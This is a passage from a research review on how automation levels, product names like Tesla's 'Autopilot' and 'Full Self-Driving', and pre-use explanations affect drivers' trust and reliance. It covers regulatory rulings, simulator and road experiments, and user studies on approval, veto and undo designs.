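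The name "Autopilot" also has a legitimate technical meaning. A Level 2 system, like a ship's autopilot, needs someone to keep watch. A professional pilot would probably understand the word that way, but nearly half of the drivers asked about it in Teoh's survey thought they could let go of the wheel.

Administrative law judge Juliet Cox ruled against Tesla on both names after a five-day hearing in July 2025. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes her decision as placing "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity and calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Cox also held that the DMV may act to prevent deceptive advertising without evidence that a particular advertisement has deceived or harmed anyone, according to *Tesla engaged in deceptive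 marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*, a December 2025 report.

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the DMV accepted her findings on December 16, 2025 but reduced the penalty. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla stopped using the term in its Californian marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that there would be no suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

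The remedy is slightly odd because the judge considered "Autopilot" ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving" false, yet Tesla had to drop the ambiguous name and could keep the false one by adding "(Supervised)". By the logic of J3016, a car that a person must supervise is not fully self-driving, so the new name contradicts itself. It does at least indicate the driver's duty, which "Autopilot" never did.

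Tesla complied with the decision but asked the Superior Court of California to overturn it in a complaint dated February 13, 2026. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's arguments that the DMV presented no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. According to Electrek, Tesla also argues that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The court appears not to have ruled by December 2026, so the DMV's decision stands.

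Tesla has a point about the evidence. The regulator could win without showing that anyone was deceived or measuring what drivers believe, so its victory does not establish that the names changed anyone's trust. The argument that warnings are enough is weaker, because many of Czupi and Shi's participants who were shown advertising-style names misunderstood their role just after reading a clear account of it. According to Electrek, which is openly critical of the company's conduct, Tesla's own poll found that the names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. If that description is correct, the poll also weakens Tesla's case.

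Tesla has done better in lawsuits brought by its customers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order letting Californian buyers sue as a class over its self-driving claims, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The dispute is over whether buyers can sue together, so it doesn't settle whether the advertising misled them.

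### Germany and China

A German court reached a similar conclusion more than five years before California did. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-funded body that polices unfair competition, sued Tesla over the phrases "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving". In July 2020, a regional court in Munich agreed that they misled buyers about what the car could do, and barred Tesla's German company from using them in its advertising. Tesla could appeal this first-instance judgment. InsideEVs reports that Tesla has fought off such allegations in some countries, so the 2020 ruling alone is a poor guide to what the company may say in Germany today.

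Carmakers in China have used the levels themselves as marketing. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes firms competing with labels such as "L2.5" and "L2.9", claims that "didn't need verification—only belief". These levels don't exist, and the labels mislead in the same way as "Level 2-plus". The decimal point also makes them seem more authoritative, and "L2.9" suggests that only a tenth of the driver's job is left.

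Gasgoo, a Chinese motor-industry news service, thinks a new mandatory standard, GB 47955, will put an end to labels like "L2.9". China issued the standard in June 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Xinhua's summary lists requirements for functions, data recording, the design of controls and displays, user instructions and user training, but does not mention marketing terms. Any effect on the labels may therefore be indirect. The standard sets safety requirements for three types of driver-assistance system, which cover driving in a single lane, driving across several lanes and following a navigation route. Buyers who know which type a car has may have less use for a label like "L2.9".

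Chinese advertising law already offers a more direct remedy. *智驾宣传迎最严红线* by 星辰失控者 (2026), a motoring column on the portal Sina, describes guidance that a research centre of the public security ministry published in April 2025. According to the column, a company that misleads buyers by presenting a Level 2 system as "autonomous driving" can be guilty of false advertising. The fine is five to ten times the cost of the advertisement, and in serious cases the company can lose its business licence. If the advertising leads to deaths or other grave harm, the people responsible could face up to two years in prison.

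The column is self-published and names no company that has paid such a fine, so it is better evidence of how strict the rules could be than of how strictly officials apply them. It also predicts that regulators will count it as overpromising to sell a function that will only arrive with a later update. Tesla's defence of the word "capability" in California would be weak under that rule.

The British limits on marketing terms and, as the columnist describes it, Chinese law both draw the line between Levels 2 and 3, as J3016 does. Authorities can use this distinction even if no driver has heard of the levels.

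### Has a new name changed how anyone drives?

The California DMV confirmed that Tesla had changed its marketing, but it did not report any change in what drivers believe or do. Such a change would be difficult to measure now. Electrek reports that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, at about the same time as it dropped the name, and began to sell Full Self-Driving only by monthly subscription. If new Tesla owners watch the road more or less than earlier owners did, the cause could be the name, the different software, or a difference in who pays $99 a month for Full Self-Driving.

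Europe might offer a comparison, since heise reports that Tesla still sold the older packages there after the American change. But European roads and rules also differ, and researchers would need records of where drivers on both continents looked before and after the change.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving each group of drivers the same car, instructions and warnings, and changing only the car's name. Czupi and Shi changed the reminders along with the names. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (2024) gave one real system two invented names, AutonoDrive and DriveAssist, but also changed the emphasis of the training.

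Even a well-designed comparison might find only a small effect at first, because a rule about marketing mainly reaches prospective buyers, who are also the people Teoh's survey describes best. Someone who bought a Tesla with "Autopilot" in 2019 has called it that ever since and may never look at the company's website again.

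## Does explaining the level and its limits correct reliance?

Carmakers and dealers can add to the first impression a product name gives by explaining what the driver must do and where the system will fail. Supporters of levels expect these explanations to improve reliance, so that drivers who understand them watch the road when they have to supervise, take over promptly when the car asks, and leave the system alone when it can handle the situation. Several research groups have varied what they told people about a car and measured trust, behaviour or both.

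### One video with two endings

Only one of these experiments taught people the SAE levels. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, put 134 people in a driving simulator with a Level 3 system. Everyone first watched a video that explained the driver's role at each level, then the abilities, limits and controls of the system they were about to use. For half, the video ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over. For the other half, it ended with benefits that Levels 4 and 5 might bring one day, such as free time while commuting. The researchers intended this ending to inflate people's opinion of the Level 3 system. Neither the participant nor the experimenter in the room knew which ending had played.

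After some practice, each person made three motorway drives of seven to ten minutes while doing sums with six-digit numbers on a tablet. They believed that their pay depended on both the sums and their safety. Each drive ended in a doubtful situation:

1. The car changed lanes late and passed a slower vehicle closely.
2. A bus hid a broken-down vehicle, and the driver had to take over. The system chimed once to signal that it was unsure, then three times to request a take-over.
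3. The car braked late for a slower vehicle.

The two endings produced no significant differences in how much people trusted the system, how reliable they thought it was, how they watched the road, or how they took over. The people who had heard about future benefits said they were more familiar with such systems, although both groups rated themselves as unfamiliar. There were three collisions, two of them in the group that had received the reminder.

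The null result for take-over time is more precise than the one for watching the road. The group that had heard about future benefits took over an estimated 0.13 seconds faster. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.38 seconds faster to 0.11 seconds slower, so hearing about those benefits is unlikely to have delayed people much. For time spent looking at the road, the interval runs from about 36 percent less to 15 percent more, which includes drops large enough to matter.

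The reminder also set a stricter requirement than Level 3, which requires only that the person stay ready to respond. Someone who did sums until the chime sounded would have met the Level 3 standard but ignored the reminder. Most people were more cautious than that. Souders and colleagues counted 321 take-overs in about 400 drives, although only one drive in three required one. A reminder can do little to correct reliance when people are already this wary.

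The biggest gap in the study is that every participant received the lesson on levels. Souders and colleagues regret having no group without it, because they could not check whether teaching the levels affects monitoring or take-overs. They did find that the last part of the lesson mattered little.

### When the practice differs as well as the words

An earlier German experiment found much larger effects. In 2018, Körber and colleagues gave 40 people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. Those given the trust-raising material spent less time watching the road. When they had to take over to avoid a collision, they took about 1.2 seconds longer on average, and six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

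However, the groups had also practised differently, as Souders and colleagues point out. The lowered-trust group had rehearsed an urgent take-over like the one in the test, while the other group had practised on a clear road with nothing to avoid. Some of the six crashes may reflect a lack of rehearsal instead of too much trust. When Souders and colleagues gave everyone the same practice and changed only the end of a video, the difference in take-overs disappeared. That doesn't prove that practice was responsible, because the introductions in the German study also differed more from each other than the two videos did. It is still a reason not to credit the written warning with preventing six crashes.

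Printed information alone did not help in a 2019 experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues, cited by Souders and colleagues. People who received something like an owner's manual for a partially automated car were no better at recognising when they had to take over.

Practice has clearer benefits. Over the three drives that Souders and colleagues studied, people came to leave more time before a possible collision and to steer and brake less violently. Everyone met the situations in the same order, so some of the gain could be because the last one was less urgent. People also looked at the road less in the later drives. They may have learned to check it more efficiently, as the researchers suggest, or grown complacent.

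Souders and colleagues suggest that licensing authorities could certify drivers for Level 3, which would require agreement on what a competent user does. In 2025, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues explored this question by asking eight professional driving assessors to think aloud in real traffic jams, in a car that appeared to drive itself. One theme in their comments was that trust and action require continuous awareness of the situation. This resembles the duty in the video reminder, and both exceed what Level 3 requires. A driving test based on continuous awareness would be safer than the standard requires, but it would teach drivers that they may not stop monitoring the road, even though being allowed to do so is what distinguishes Level 3 from Level 2.

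### The same Cadillac with two introductions

A test on a public road is valuable because simulators carry no real danger. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. The car was a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, but the researchers covered the badges and gave the system one of two invented names.

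The material for "DriveAssist" stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the material for "AutonoDrive" stressed the system's abilities and how much work it saved. A photograph in the DriveAssist booklet showed the driver's hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed the driver smiling with her hands behind her head. Both versions contained the same safety facts. Each person either read the booklet, watched a video of about seven minutes, or rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system on a motorway. They then drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with another researcher in the passenger seat.

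After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could let go of the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to act. Their beliefs about the car and their driving still differed between the versions of the training.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, across the drive | 77% | 88% |
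| Time with feet away from the pedals, across the drive | 54% | 70% |
| Still knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |

Letting go of the wheel is not misuse in this car, so the first three rows measure confidence rather than error. The last row is more worrying, and the other answers are consistent with it. The questionnaire described eight possible collisions, including a car moving over from the next lane and a deer walking towards the road. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight cases that the system would avoid a crash without help. Super Cruise could not take evasive action, so this confidence was misplaced in most of the cases. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

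These drivers were overconfident even though they knew they had to supervise the car. They did not know from this rule which hazards the car would miss. If they expect it to handle a deer, they may watch the road as instructed and still brake too late.

Singer and Jenness also tested a sudden handover. Near the end of the motorway, the car left the area that Super Cruise had mapped and returned control to the driver without advance notice, using only beeps and a flashing red light on the wheel to signal the change. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take hold of the wheel, but the slowest took 12. About one in five needed more than four seconds, the researchers' limit for an appropriate response. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23 percent took longer than five seconds, compared with 6 percent of DriveAssist drivers, but the effect of branding was not statistically significant.

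The type of training did have a significant effect. Drivers who had ridden with a demonstrator were the least likely to respond within four seconds. They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who had read the booklet and 49 percent for those who had watched the video. Yet they found their training more useful for learning to switch the system on than the video group did. Singer and Jenness suggest that they were more confident because they had already seen the system work. A smooth ride with an expert teaches people which buttons to press, but it also lets them watch the system drive for several miles without a problem. A test drive from a dealership could have the same effect.

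The handover was an imperfect test because the researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened some response times. Some drivers may also have ignored the alarm because the expert beside them seemed calm. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name either, because the pictures, wording and tone changed with it. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 percent said afterwards that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group as a whole still overestimated the car.

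### Does experience override the first explanation?

As Singer and Jenness expected, half an hour of driving brought the two groups' beliefs closer together, but often by making the better-informed group less accurate. The groups differed significantly on all eight collision questions before the drive and on only three afterwards. The AutonoDrive group's answers to these questions did not change significantly, but the DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the eight situations. Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a bend if its set speed was too high, and afterwards 62 percent did.

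Beggiato and Krems had more encouraging results in 2013, in an experiment described by Singer and Jenness. In it, 51 people each read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, then used it on three simulator drives over six weeks. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. At first, the readers had very different ideas of what the system could do, but their beliefs became more accurate as they drove.

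Trust rose among people given the accurate description and among those warned about imaginary problems. It fell among people who had not been told about the real problems, and they ended up trusting the system least. A company that exaggerates may therefore eventually lose trust if its customers run into the problems it left out.

That condition probably explains why the two experiments disagree. Drivers in the road study travelled in dry daylight on a quiet motorway, where little happened to prove them wrong. A pleasant drive may have raised their opinion of everything about the car, including abilities it didn't have and had given no sign of having. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the related pattern described earlier, in which drivers gradually forgot limits they had read about but never encountered.

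Experience corrects drivers' beliefs about common events but can weaken the effect of warnings about rare ones. By the time a rare failure occurs, most owners have had many trouble-free drives, which can outweigh a sentence in the manual. Teaching the limits only on the day of sale gives owners the lesson long before they need it.

Even frequent failures may not lead drivers to trust a system the right amount. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi and colleagues had 15 drivers use adaptive cruise control in a simulator over ten days. The system worked all the time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Trust grew in the group with the reliable system, and reliability influenced trust ratings overall, but the researchers also found evidence of trust that did not match the system's actual reliability. The three groups are too small to show how large the mismatch usually is, but the study is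 a reason not to assume that drivers will work out a system's reliability for themselves.

### Explaining a malfunction in advance

Drivers who lose trust whenever something goes wrong may stop using a system that is still worth using. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two simulator experiments on this problem, in which people repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7 during a single drive. When the car malfunctioned, it gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

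The first experiment had 31 participants. Among those who experienced the malfunction, average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after another successful overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the automated drive, they trusted the car about as much as people who had seen no malfunction.

Trust also dipped after the first take-over request and then recovered. The dip is odd, because such requests are part of how a Level 3 system is defined to work. People may not have absorbed that they would have to take over, or they may have learned that the car's limits were narrower than they had thought. Trust fell again after a second request and had not recovered when the experiment ended.

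The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation could prevent the dip. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

| Group that met the malfunction | Trust before | Just after | After more driving |
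|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation and practice stop | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Brief explanation only | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

People given the detailed explanation did not start the drive with significantly less trust. This should reassure carmakers who worry that talking about faults will frighten customers away. Kraus and colleagues conclude that the explanation prevented the dip in trust by giving people accurate expectations.

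The evidence for that is suggestive but weak. The dip in trust was statistically significant in one group and not in the other, but the researchers did not test whether the two groups differed, and each had only 11 or 12 people. The explanation also came with a practice stop, so either could have helped. A comparison with the first experiment favours the explanation over the practice stop, because everyone in that experiment had experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice and trust still dipped when another occurred.

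Kraus and colleagues did not vary how often the car failed or measure behaviour, so their results don't show whether the steadier trust was better calibrated. People who know the cause of a fault may have already allowed for it, and so have no reason to trust the car less when it happens. But an explanation could also make them too forgiving of a car that fails more often than it should. The malfunction was also mild. The car brought itself to a safe stop, so it was reasonable for trust to return quickly to its earlier level, which it wouldn't have been if the car had steered towards a barrier.

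### Equal trust in a strong car and a weak one

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, did vary how good the car was. Their approach, which they call "informed safety", is to tell people what a system's limits are and why they exist. A rule such as "the system does not work in fog" covers only fog, but someone who knows that the car depends on a camera that needs a clear view can work out that snow, heavy rain and low sun may cause trouble too.

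The 48 participants who completed the study sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated car with an emergency stop button. The car met five hazards on a route around a university campus, such as a pedestrian who suddenly turned into its path. A strong version of the car could handle four of the hazards and a weak version only one. The researchers describe both versions as Level 4, so anyone who knew only the level could not have told them apart and would have thought there was nothing for a passenger to do.

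To make the outcome matter, participants earned a point for each second of automated driving and 200 for each necessary stop. They lost 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the run. Twenty-one people rode twice in the weak car and twelve rode twice in the strong one. Before the second run, a researcher explained the car's abilities and limits.

| Average per person | Weak car, before explanation | Weak car, after | Strong car, before explanation | Strong car, after |
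|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, 0 to 100 | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Unnecessary stops | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Accidents | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Khastgir and colleagues interpret the similar trust scores after the explanation as a sign of appropriate calibration, but on the usual meaning of calibrated trust, the scores suggest poor calibration. One car handled four times as many hazards as the other, so people should have trusted it much more. The gap between their ratings of the two cars was 22 points before the explanation and only 5 points after it, which means that resolution, in Lee and See's terms, had become worse.

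The two cars probably received similar trust scores because of how the researchers defined trust: participants rated whether the system "does what it says on the box". A weak car can do that as well as a strong one if its description is honest. For example, if the researcher says that the camera will miss things in fog, and it does, the car has matched its description. The similar scores therefore make sense as a judgement of how well the cars matched their descriptions, but they are a poor measure of how far people were willing to depend on either car.

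Behaviour is a better guide to reliance. After the explanation, people in the weak car reported twice as much trust but depended on the car less. They pressed the stop button more often when they didn't need to, and they had fewer accidents. Judging by a questionnaire alone, we would have thought the explanation had made them dangerously confident. In the strong car, neither unnecessary stops nor accidents changed significantly. The explanation seems to have improved reliance by making people warier of the weak car, where caution was warranted.

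Some of that improvement could have come from what participants learned by crashing. The explanation always came before the second run, and by then every participant in the weak car had already crashed it once. The study had a control group of 15 people who received no explanation, but they changed cars between runs, so their results can't show what people learn from a second run in the same car. The early crashes also distort the count of unnecessary stops, because a run that ends early leaves less time to press the button.

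Khastgir and colleagues recognise that a manufacturer could take their trust scores as a reason to sell a weak system with a good explanation. They advise against this because of the unnecessary stops, and recommend building capable systems and explaining their remaining limits. They also think an explanation given beforehand is not enough. A passenger who knows that a camera works poorly in fog still cannot tell whether it has detected the traffic light ahead. Several participants complained that the car gave no warnings, and most accidents happened because people intervened too late rather than not at all.

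### No experiment changed only the level

The table sets out what each group of researchers changed. Sample sizes are for the people who completed the experiment.

| Study | What differed | People | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souders and colleagues | End of a video on the SAE levels | 134 | Trust, glances, take-overs | None significant, apart from a rise in reported familiarity |
| Körber and colleagues | Trust-promoting or trust-lowering introduction, and practice | 40 | Trust, glances, take-overs | Promoted trust led to less watching, later take-overs and six crashes |
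| Singer and Jenness | Name and emphasis, and type of training | 90 | Beliefs, hands and feet, handover | Stress on abilities raised confidence; a demonstration slowed the handover |
| Beggiato and Krems | Accurate, incomplete or wrongly negative description | 51 | Beliefs and trust over six weeks | Beliefs converged on the truth; hiding problems led to the lowest trust |
| Kraus and colleagues, second experiment | Explanation and practice of a malfunction, and whether one occurred | 47 | Trust | No significant dip after the malfunction with the fuller explanation |
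| Khastgir and colleagues | Explanation of limits, and ability of the car | 48 | Trust, unnecessary stops, accidents | Trust rose for both cars; accidents fell in the weak one |

These studies provide no direct evidence that a level, by itself, makes drivers rely on a car more or less appropriately. None of the researchers told one group that a car was Level 2 and another that it was Level 3, or told only one group the level, while keeping everything else the same. Metz and colleagues came close when they compared descriptions based on two taxonomies, but they measured only understanding.

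The experiments show that a test of whether explaining the level and its limits corrects reliance would have to measure behaviour, because drivers' reported trust and their actual reliance moved in opposite directions in the weak car. It would also need at least two cars of different quality at the same level, to show whether a label brings reliance closer to what each car's quality justifies. The researchers would have to give everyone the same practice and keep people driving long enough for the effect of the first lesson to fade.

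Such a study would also have to be large. With 67 people in each group, as Souders and colleagues had, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation with the same probability would take nearly 400 people in each group. An effect that small could still matter across millions of cars. The study would probably have to begin in a simulator, because it would be irresponsible to tell drivers on a public road that a Level 2 car will watch the traffic for them.

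## Does trust follow the machine's real authority?

The experiments on explanations varied what people were told about a machine. Other researchers have varied what the machine is allowed to do and then measured trust. A scale can guide people's trust only if the differences between its levels matter to them, and these studies test whether they do. If people trust a computer that acts unless someone vetoes it as much as one that waits for approval, they have missed the distinction or do not care about it, and a label stating the level is unlikely to help them.

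A single scale would be most useful if trust changed steadily with authority, because designers could then use one number to predict how people respond to a new machine. It would still be somewhat useful if trust peaked in the middle of the scale, since designers could aim for that range. But if trust depends mainly on the task, the same number will go with different amounts of trust in different machines.

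### Asking for approval or waiting for a veto

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, put 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 in a moving simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The car drove itself at 60 kilometres an hour on a two-lane motorway until it caught up with traffic moving at 20. Cars in the next lane were passing at 60, with long gaps between them. Each driver tried four designs, corresponding to steps 3 to 6 of the ten-step scale, in an order that varied between drivers.

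| Design | What the car does behind slow traffic | If the driver does nothing | Drivers who changed lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Slows down and displays a notice about the traffic | Stays in lane | 34 by hand |
| Suggest | Advises the driver to take over and overtake | Stays in lane | 37 by hand |
| Approval | Offers to overtake if the driver presses a button within six seconds | Stays in lane | 36 by automation, 2 by hand |
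| Veto | Announces that it will overtake unless the driver presses a button within six seconds | Overtakes | 25 by automation, 9 by hand |

All four designs count as Level 3, so the SAE level could not have told drivers which one they had.

After the last drive, the drivers marked how trustworthy each design was on a line from 0 to 10. They trusted the veto design significantly less than the two designs that could not overtake at all. The approval design scored only marginally higher than the veto design, and Muslim and colleagues report no significant difference between them. Their figures therefore don't fully support their conclusion that drivers trusted the approval design more than the veto design.

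The change from approval to veto affected the drivers' behaviour much more clearly than their trust ratings. With the approval design, 36 of the 40 drivers let the car overtake, but with the veto design only 25 did. All 25 also pressed the button to approve the overtake in the approval design. Eleven drivers therefore accepted an automatic overtake only when they had to approve it first, and none accepted it only under the veto design. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven in about one in a thousand experiments.

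Drivers said they found it hard to trust a car that gave them six seconds to decide while faster vehicles were passing. They objected to the length of the countdown, not necessarily to the veto itself. They might have trusted a car more if it gave 20 seconds' notice, yet it would be at the same step of the scale, which specifies only that the time is limited.

Asking for approval did not ensure that drivers checked the road. Eleven of the 36 who approved the manoeuvre pressed the button without looking in the mirror, whereas everyone who changed lanes by hand checked it for at least two seconds first. The automatic overtakes left an average time gap of about half a second to the nearest vehicle in the passing lane, compared with roughly a second when people steered. The recommended gap is three seconds. Nobody crashed, but many drivers approved a tighter manoeuvre than they would have made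 themselves, and they still rated the design above the middle of the trust scale.

### Keeping control where it matters

A machine that asks permission for everything can wear people out, so some designers let it act alone on routine matters and ask only about risky ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this arrangement with 450 people in the United States. Each person supplied real personal information, including some things they did not want certain people to know. An AI agent then spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues at a weekly meeting or simulated relatives planning a trip. The agent had one of three kinds of authority:

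- No autonomy. The user approved or edited every message before the agent sent it.
- Risk-contingent autonomy. The agent sent messages by itself, but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the user approved.
- Full autonomy. The agent sent everything, and the user could only watch.

People with the risk-contingent agent were less concerned about privacy than people who approved every message, by an estimated 0.79 on the researchers' scale, and their trust was 0.49 higher. Full autonomy had no significant effect on privacy concern or trust. With about 50 people in each version of the experiment, the study could have missed a modest effect of full autonomy, but trust clearly did not fall sharply as the agent gained authority.

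Users who approved every message had the most formal control, but users of the risk-contingent agent felt more in control and were better at noticing when a message revealed private information. All versions used the same method of detecting sensitive information and the same reminder, so better detection by the agent does not explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that people who must approve everything start approving by habit, as Feng and colleagues feared. The result on leaks suggests that people's oversight improved along with their trust, which a higher trust score alone could not have shown.

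Zhang and colleagues also varied how much personal information the agent could access. Giving it none raised trust by 0.97, and withholding only what the user had marked as sensitive raised it by 0.88. Both effects were larger than that of risk-contingent autonomy, whose advantage was greatest when the agent had access to everything. A scale of authority would not record this difference, because two agents can have the same permission to send messages even if one has access to a user's medical history and the other has no information about the user.

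Another way to preserve control is to let the machine act first and let the person undo the action. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared this with asking first and with full automation. The system recognised medicines and recorded when people took them. One version saved each record only after the user confirmed it. Another saved the record automatically but offered an undo button. The fully automatic version also started recognition by itself and offered no routine undo. Participants used placebos or empty containers to act out taking a medicine on time, responding to a reminder, and picking up the wrong medicine.

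| Measure | Confirmation first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance, 1 to 5 (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control, 1 to 5 (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance, 1 to 5 (32 people) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| People who ranked it first (of 32) | 12 | 17 | 3 |

The trust scores seem to peak in the middle, but the only significant difference is between the version with undo and the fully automatic one, so the data cannot show that people trusted undo more than confirmation. The trust score also included a question about double-checking the system's output, so it partly measures careful reliance.

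Between the version with undo and the fully automatic one, the score for control fell by 0.87 of a point, while the score for trust fell by only 0.28. This makes sense because the system recognised medicines in the same way each time, and someone can believe that a machine is accurate and still dislike having no way to correct it. The experiment cannot show whether people missed the undo button or objected to the system starting on its own, because both changed together.

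In interviews with 11 older adults, however, several preferred full automation to having more control because of poor memory, weak eyesight, trembling hands or trouble pressing small buttons. The undo button offers little protection to someone who cannot see or press it. A design that gives these people less formal control may be easier for them to use, although the study did not test whether it would keep their medication records accurate.

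### Preferences that change with the task

These experiments set the machine's authority and then measured trust. Two studies of cars instead gave people several situations or jobs and asked how much authority they would allow. Both studies measured preferences without having anyone use a working system, so they are weaker evidence about what people would do on the road.

In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of two journeys in an automated car. In one, another car cut in dangerously close on a busy motorway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 kilometres an hour on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view from behind trees. At each stage, people chose what they would do, such as checking their phone, watching the road or taking over. The researchers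 converted each choice into an SAE level from 0 to 3 and also asked about trust in the car.

People who trusted the car more also tended to allow it more autonomy, with a correlation of 0.58. Those who trusted it more on one journey also tended to trust it more on the other, with the same correlation. But the autonomy a person allowed on the motorway was essentially uncorrelated with the autonomy they allowed near the school (−0.002).

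Tanevska and colleagues take this to mean that trust depends largely on the person, while the level of autonomy they want depends on the situation. One participant expressed trust without reliance, writing, "I feel safe, but i prefer to take over". However, the analysis is preliminary, and the correlation of almost exactly zero between the levels chosen on the two journeys is suspicious. If trust is stable and also linked to the chosen level on each journey, those levels should be at least weakly related. The method of converting actions into levels may have been too crude to detect this. For example, a person who looks around at the scenery may be relaxed or may be checking for danger.

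Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, nearly all living in Germany, to choose from five levels of autonomy for each of 14 functions an in-car assistant might perform. At Level 0 the user does the job alone, and at Level 1 the system makes suggestions. At Level 2 it acts with approval, at Level 3 it acts unless vetoed, and at Level 4 it simply acts. Participants could choose more than one level for each function.

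| Function | Average preferred level, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Give a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Choose a parking space | 1.71 |
| Adjust the temperature | 1.66 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
| Change the song | 1.11 |
| Start driving | 1.07 |
| Start a movie | 0.53 |

People tended to want less autonomy for functions they thought could cause an accident, embarrass them or invade their privacy. But danger explains only part of this, because they would give an assistant more freedom to overtake than to change the song. A driver may believe that a car can judge a gap in traffic but doubt that it can guess what they want to hear. Participants also received no details of the situation, so some may have pictured an overtake on an empty road and others one in heavy traffic.

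Across all the functions, people chose approval 534 times and veto only 258 times. This matches the behaviour in the Japanese simulator, where fewer drivers accepted an overtake that would happen unless they objected. People chose full autonomy 245 times, about as often as veto. Many people who were willing to let the assistant act without asking apparently saw little value in a countdown.

Zepf and colleagues also measured where the differences in preference came from. About 20 percent of the variation was between functions and another 20 percent between people, some of whom wanted more autonomy for everything. The remaining 60 percent came from individual tastes about particular functions, mixed with random noise. A carmaker that knew both the function and the driver's general attitude would therefore still misjudge how much autonomy many people want.

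The researchers trained computer models to predict the preferred level from a function's characteristics, such as its risk and urgency. The models ranked the average preferences reasonably well for functions that were not in their training data, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.73. They predicted an individual's choice barely better than a rule that always predicted all five levels. The models could help a designer decide which functions to automate first, but they could not set the right level for a particular driver.

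### Pilots and other trained operators

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent only minutes with a system. Pilots and control-room staff train for longer and have more practice at spotting errors, so their trust might follow the system's authority more closely. The best-known reviews of research on operators and robots address parts of this question.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments but did not measure trust. As automation took over more of the work, people and machines together performed better in normal operation and people's workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed.

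The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. On a ship, this is the step from a collision-warning display to a computer that picks the new course. An operator who trusts the display too much still has to think about where to steer and may notice that something is wrong, while one who trusts the computer's course too much may not think about it at all. The finding supports marking this boundary clearly on any scale of autonomy, because misplaced trust probably does more harm beyond it. It gives no reason to think that operators become more careful when automation crosses it.

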